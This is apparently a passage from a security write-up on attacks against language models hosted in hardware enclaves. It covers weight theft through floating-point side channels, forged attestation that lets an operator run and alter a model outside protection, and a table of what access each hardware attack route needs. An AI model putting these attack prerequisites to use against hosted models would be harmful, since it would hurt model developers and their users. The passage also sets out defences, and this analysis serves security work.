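Other attacks leak weights more directly. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by observing encrypted data. Alder and colleagues recovered some weights through the floating-point settings, even in programs that used the default arithmetic unit. In a network with four inputs, they obtained the sizes, but not the signs, of 8 of the 16 first-layer weights. Resetting the floating-point settings on entry to the enclave also stops this attack.

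An attacker who knows only the architecture becomes a white-box attacker by stealing the weights, and can then use gradients to find the bits that do the most damage when flipped. The attacker still needs a way to change the weights inside the enclave, but could also use the list of bits against an unprotected copy of the same model. Stealing the weights of a publicly available model gives the attacker no new information.

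Forged attestation is more serious, because the model may never run in an enclave. An operator with a stolen attestation key can sign a false report that the right program is running in a genuine enclave. The developer checks the report, finds it valid and sends the key that decrypts the model. The operator can then run the model in ordinary memory and change any weight. A signature on the model file does not help, because the operator can remove the code that checks it.

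Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this loss of assurance by presenting the attestation of a graphics card in another computer as their own. In this way, a notebook-hosting tool and a program that gives users access to a language model both passed attestation for NVIDIA's confidential computing while running without any protection.

A customer can reduce this risk by accepting only processors on a list of those known to be in secure data centres. An attestation certificate identifies the platform, so a key stolen from a server elsewhere would fail the check. According to Chuang and colleagues, several services that rely on trusted hardware are now introducing such lists or checking where the hardware is.

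### What each route requires

| Route | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|
| Altered floating-point settings | An ordinary account that can call the enclave, and an unpatched runtime |
| Altered model file | Permission to change the file, and an enclave that does not check it |
| Plundervolt | Root access, and a processor without Intel's fix |
| PMFault | Access to the management controller on an affected board |
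| RMPocalypse and StackWarp | Control of the host of an AMD protected virtual machine |
| BadRAM | Brief access to the memory modules, and control of the host's software |
| Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail | A device fitted at a memory slot, and control of the host's software |

A tenant without special privileges can use only the floating-point attack, and only if the victim's enclave accepts calls from the tenant's program. A customer in a separate virtual machine normally cannot make such calls. A tenant who gains root access to the host, for example through the Rowhammer attacks on graphics cards, can also replace the model file and lower the voltage.

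A malicious operator working remotely has the same software routes from the start, plus the management controller. An operator who can also open the server can use the bus attacks, which a signed model file and an updated processor are not enough to stop.
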